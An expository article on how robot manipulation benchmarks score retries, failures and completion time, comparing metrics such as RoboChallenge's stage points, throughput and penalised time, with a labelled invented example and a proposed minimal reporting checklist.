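RoboChallenge is an online service that lets outside developers test their policies on real robot arms. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, divide each task into stages worth 10 points in total. A run earns a stage's points when the robot completes it, and loses half a point for each retry, such as going back for a second grasp after gripping the object in the wrong place:

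run score = points for completed stages − 0.5 × retries.

The tester ends the run after more than four failed retries in a row, or if the score for a stage falls below zero.

Success is a separate measure, which requires the robot to complete only the stages marked as critical. For opening a drawer, the robot earns 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for returning to its starting position. The last stage isn't critical, so a run can succeed with 9 points.

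Each policy gets ten runs per task, so the highest possible total is 100. The table shows some of the results.

| Policy and task | Success rate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, stack bowls | 100% | 99.5 |
| π0, stack bowls | 100% | 98.5 |
| π0.5, put pen into pencil case | 80% | 89.5 |
| π0.5, put opener in drawer | 80% | 77.5 |
| π0.5 trained on many tasks at once, put cup on coaster | 70% | 63 |
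| π0.5, fold dishcloth | 20% | 24 |
| π0, fold dishcloth | 0% | 32 |

The bowl-stacking results are the easiest to interpret because every run succeeded. Over ten runs, π0.5 lost half a point, the deduction for one retry, and π0 lost 1.5 points, equivalent to three retries.

Eight perfect successes with the can opener would have earned 80 points even if the two failures earned nothing. The actual score was 77.5, so if failed runs cannot score below zero, some successes must have lost points to retries or missed non-critical stages. On the same assumption, the policy that put a cup on a coaster lost an average of at least one point per success, which is the penalty for two retries.

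But a higher score doesn't always mean fewer retries, because failed runs also earn points for the stages they complete. π0 never folded the dishcloth, yet it outscored π0.5, which folded it twice. The 12-point gap in score between the pen and the can opener could also come largely from failed runs.

Ten runs per task is a small sample. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Yakefu and colleagues found that the person arranging the objects can also affect the result. A tester who wanted a good score learned which positions suited the policy and kept using them. The team's testers now match the objects to a reference image before each run.

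Other evaluators give credit for partial progress without penalizing retries. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks policies for household tasks by the share of sub-goals they complete. *ReTouch* (2026), which tests a policy that uses touch, allows unlimited regrasps within 60 or 120 seconds. In one of its tasks, the robot scores 0.4 for grasping a pipette and up to 0.6 more for pressing its button. The paper calls the average of these scores the "Success Rate", so a policy that always grasped the pipette but never pressed the button would have a success rate of 40% without ever completing the task.

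### Charging for time

Throughput is the number of successful runs divided by total robot time, so retries lower it by using more time. Amin and colleagues used it to track their robots' progress. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports it for three precise tasks, including threading a nut onto a peg, alongside the success rate, the time successful runs take and how often people intervene while the robot collects training data. A policy can raise its throughput by abandoning difficult runs early, since a quick failure uses little robot time. Throughput also ignores the time a person spends resetting the scene.

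Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, use a version called throughput with regret, which comes from earlier work on speeding up robots. Each success at time t earns 1/t, and each failure costs 1/t_max, where t_max is the time limit. The score is the average over N runs, multiplied by 60 to give successes per minute:

throughput with regret = (60/N) × [Σ 1/t over successes − failures/t_max].

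Abandoning a run early doesn't improve this score, because every failure lowers it by the same amount. But very fast successes can make up for many failures. With a 60-second limit, a policy that succeeds in 3 seconds on 30% of runs scores 5.3, the same as one that succeeds in 10 seconds on 90% of runs.

Moon and colleagues' tests of a robot stacking cups show a milder version of this. At one speed setting, their policy succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, averaged 3.50 seconds and scored 16.4. At a faster setting, it succeeded in 28 runs but averaged 3.25 seconds and scored higher, at 16.8.

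The measure doesn't penalize rough movement either. In simulation, Moon and colleagues played back an ordinary policy's movements faster than normal. When they increased the speed from about 1.9 to 2.5 times normal, the success rate stayed at 53% and the jerk almost doubled, yet the score rose from 3.55 to 3.86. The success rate had been 46% at normal speed, and they note that speed alone can raise it because slow runs hit the time limit.

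Another option is to report the average completion time, with a penalty for failures. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*, do this for two-armed robots. Each failure counts as twice the policy's own average time for a success. If s is the success rate, this simplifies to

penalised time = (2 − s) × average time of successful runs.

Lower is better, and the measure is undefined if no run succeeds. Failures can at most double the time, so a fast policy can fail very often and still do well. A policy that succeeds in 5 seconds on a tenth of its runs scores 9.5 seconds, which beats one that always succeeds in 10 seconds. Hu and colleagues print the success rate next to each time, so readers could spot such cases.

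*VICX* (2026), which plans robot movements by generating video, counts planning cycles instead of seconds. A successful run counts as the number of cycles it used, and a failed run counts as the full budget of ten. Because the penalty for failure is fixed, a policy can't reduce it by rushing. However, the choice of budget determines how many extra cycles are worth using to avoid a failure.

### Limits written into the success check

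Some tasks count repetition as an error. *FM-VLA* has one task in which the robot must not lift a cup twice, and another in which it must press a button a set number of times (one, two or three) and fails if it presses too few or too many times.

The button rule handles retries well. A press counts only if the button clicks, so a robot that taps too softly can try again without penalty. The check penalises only extra clicks, which the person asked the robot to avoid.

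The cup rule is less precise because a robot that lifts a cup, loses its grip and lifts it again could fail even if it remembers where it has looked. A strict limit also removes any benefit from continuing after the robot breaks the rule, even if it could still finish the job.

### The same policies under different rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Two policies each get ten runs at putting a cup on a plate. Every attempt takes 10 seconds, and the time limit is 60 seconds.

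- The clean policy succeeds on the first attempt in seven runs. In the other three, it misses once and freezes until time runs out.
- The persistent policy succeeds on the first attempt in four runs, on the second in two, and on the third, fourth and fifth in one each. In the last run, it misses six times.

A third policy is identical to the persistent one except that it ends the run after its first miss, so it has four successes and six quick failures.

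In the rules that use stages, reaching the cup earns 3 points, lifting it 4 and placing it 3. The robot misses only while trying to grasp the cup, so failed runs keep the 3 points for reaching it.

| Rule | Clean | Persistent | Stops after a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 70% | **90%** | 40% |
| Stage points, free retries | 79 | **93** | 58 |
| Stage points, half a point off per retry | 79 | **85** | 58 |
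| Throughput, per hour | 101 | 125 | **144** |
| Throughput with regret, per minute | **3.9** | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Penalised time (lower is better) | **13.0 s** | 24.4 s | 16.0 s |
| Average attempts, each failure counted as six (lower is better) | **2.5** | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Average attempts, each failure counted as ten (lower is better) | 3.7 | **3.0** | 6.4 |
| Success, but any second attempt fails the run | **70%** | 40% | 40% |

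The persistent policy scores better than the clean one on success rate, both stage scores and throughput, but worse on penalised time and throughput with regret. The two throughput measures disagree because one divides total successes by total time, while the other gives a 10-second success five times the credit of a 50-second one. Counting attempts can favour either policy, depending on the penalty for a failure.

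Yakefu and colleagues' half-point penalty for a retry is too small to change the order here. After a miss, 7 points are still available, so another try raises the expected score if it has more than about a 7% chance of working (assuming a robot that lifts the cup also places it).

### When a penalty rewards giving up

Penalising retries could teach robots to give up, but the last column shows that this depends on the rule. If the persistent policy stopped after its first miss, it would succeed less than half as often, yet its throughput would improve from 125 to 144 per hour and its penalised time from 24.4 to 16 seconds. Stopping would not change its score under the rule that fails any second attempt, and would worsen it under the other rules in the table.

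Counting the time between runs would reduce this problem for throughput. If someone needs more than 2.8 seconds to reset the scene after each run, the persistent policy has higher throughput than the one that gives up. Telrandhe and Sharma make a similar point about overheads on their real arm, which spent about a quarter of its time returning home and waiting for the object detector.

A penalty on attempts can also encourage hesitation. Suppose the clean policy took 50 seconds instead of 10 to line up each successful grasp. Its stage scores would stay the same, because they don't depend on time, but its throughput would fall from 101 to 48 per hour. A penalty on time can instead encourage the robot to grab before it is ready.

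These incentives affect a policy only if developers train on the score or use it to choose between versions. Some evidence suggests that penalties in training can make a policy worse. When Hao and colleagues taught a policy only which actions to avoid after a failure, it did worse than one that simply tried again.

### A towel and a glass

How much a failed attempt should lower the score depends on what the robot is handling. A robot that misses a towel usually loses only a few seconds, but one that misses a glass might break it.

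Let c be the cost of a failed attempt, measured so that a success is worth 1. Then

value per run = success rate − c × failed attempts per run.

The clean policy averages 0.3 failed attempts per run and the persistent one averages 1.7. The persistent policy is better if c is below 1/7, or about 0.14.

For a towel, the penalty c for each failed attempt might be 0.01, which gives the persistent policy a value of 0.88 and the clean one 0.70. For a glass, if 3% of failed attempts break it and a broken glass cancels out ten successes, c is 0.3. The persistent policy's value is then 0.39 and the clean one's is 0.61.

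This formula deducts points for a miss, whether or not the robot retries. Yakefu and colleagues' rule deducts points for a retry, so a robot that misses and freezes keeps all the points it has earned so far, while one that misses and tries again loses some. Deducting for misses seems fairer, because the first miss can do the same damage whatever the robot does next.

Subtracting a penalty c for each failed attempt can make stopping the better choice. If a success scores 1 and c = 0.3, another attempt raises the expected score only if its chance of success is above 23%. The owner of an expensive glass may want the robot to stop when its chance is lower than that, so a robot that gives up isn't always responding to a bad incentive.

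A single penalty for every miss also doesn't account for why the attempt failed. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of retries after a near miss completed the subtask. No retry did so after the robot had gone for the wrong object, in any of six combinations of model and interface, though there were only 5 to 14 such retries per model.

### What people want to know

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, asked people without robotics expertise what they would want to know before letting a robot do a task in their home. The analysis included 101 online participants, who saw results and videos from published robot tests. The researchers varied whether participants also saw success rates, descriptions of likely failures, both or neither.

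Among participants, 84% agreed that a success rate on a similar task was useful, and 71% said the same about a description of how the robot had failed on one. Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the robot, while descriptions of failures made them feel better informed but not more comfortable.

An open question asked what else would help. The researchers labelled the answers by topic:

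| Topic | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| More of the same kinds of information | 38 |
| How often and in what ways the robot fails | 23 |
| How fast it works | 8 |
| How serious its failures are | 7 |
| Whether it can recover from a failure | 5 |

Few people mentioned recovery, but the rest may also have cared about it, since they had to think of it themselves. Participants also didn't compare a clean success with a messy one, so the study can't show how much evaluators should deduct for a retry.

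In a smaller in-person study, 14 people watched an arm put soup cans on a shelf. One asked, "In the case of failure will it damage anything or anyone". Another worried about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor. These answers suggest that some people care what a failed attempt does to their home, as well as whether the robot eventually succeeds.

### Reporting both rates

Evaluators can report the first-attempt success rate and the final success rate side by side, as Dong and colleagues do, instead of choosing one penalty for retries that applies to every user. In the invented example, the clean policy gets 70% on both, while the persistent one gets 40% on the first attempt and 90% by the end. Readers can then choose a robot for their own task, looking mainly at the first-attempt rate for handling glasses and the final rate for sorting towels.

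If final success and first-attempt success are reported separately, a robot also can't improve either number by giving up, though it could still hesitate before its first attempt. A leaderboard that needs a single order could rank policies by final success and show first-attempt success in the next column. The main drawback is that evaluators have to define and count attempts, which takes more work than checking where the cup ended up.

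Reporting two rates still doesn't show whether recovered successes needed two attempts or six, or whether the robot knocked anything over. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, had already recommended reporting more than the success rate. In one successful run of a policy they tested for pushing a bowl, the robot reached the bowl almost immediately and finished in 4 seconds. In another successful run of the same policy, it moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it and took 15 seconds.

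They recommend that researchers write detailed success criteria before testing, and that a different person judge the runs. They recommend this partly because three of them disagreed about a run in which a robot poured ice into a sink, hesitated while putting the cup down and tipped it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that evaluators answer yes-or-no questions during each run, such as whether the robot hit anything. Evaluators could easily add "Did the robot need more than one attempt?" Software can check some conditions automatically. One rule described in their paper requires an arm to pick up a dropped spatula within 10 seconds, which would test recovery directly.

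In an example report, Kress-Gazit and colleagues compare two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the second in 14 of 20. When the first policy failed, it had usually missed or dropped the bar, so better grasping would help it. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place.

### A minimal report

A report on a manipulation policy should include at least:

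1. **The success check.** State what counts as success, how long it must last and whether the run ends there.
2. **The time limit.** State how the evaluator chose it, and whether the clock runs while the policy computes its next move.
3. **The attempt rule.** State what starts and ends an attempt.
4. **Both success rates.** Give first-attempt and final successes as counts out of all runs, with confidence intervals.
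5. **Attempts per run.** Include failed runs, and list the numbers instead of giving only an average.
6. **Times.** Give the time of each success and say how each failed run ended.
7. **Side effects and help.** Record drops, damage, other objects moved and any human assistance. Gao and colleagues list dependence on human assistance among the things that evaluators must measure.
8. **Recordings.** Publish the video and robot logs, so that others can apply a different attempt rule or a different price.

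Most of the results fit in a small table. Here they are for the two invented policies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Clean | Persistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-attempt successes | 7 of 10 (40–89%) | 4 of 10 (17–69%) |
| Successes within 60 s | 7 of 10 (40–89%) | 9 of 10 (60–98%) |
| Attempts in successful runs | 1 in all seven | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Attempts in failed runs | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
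| Median time to success | 10 s | 20 s |
| How failed runs ended | Froze after a miss | Still trying at the time limit |
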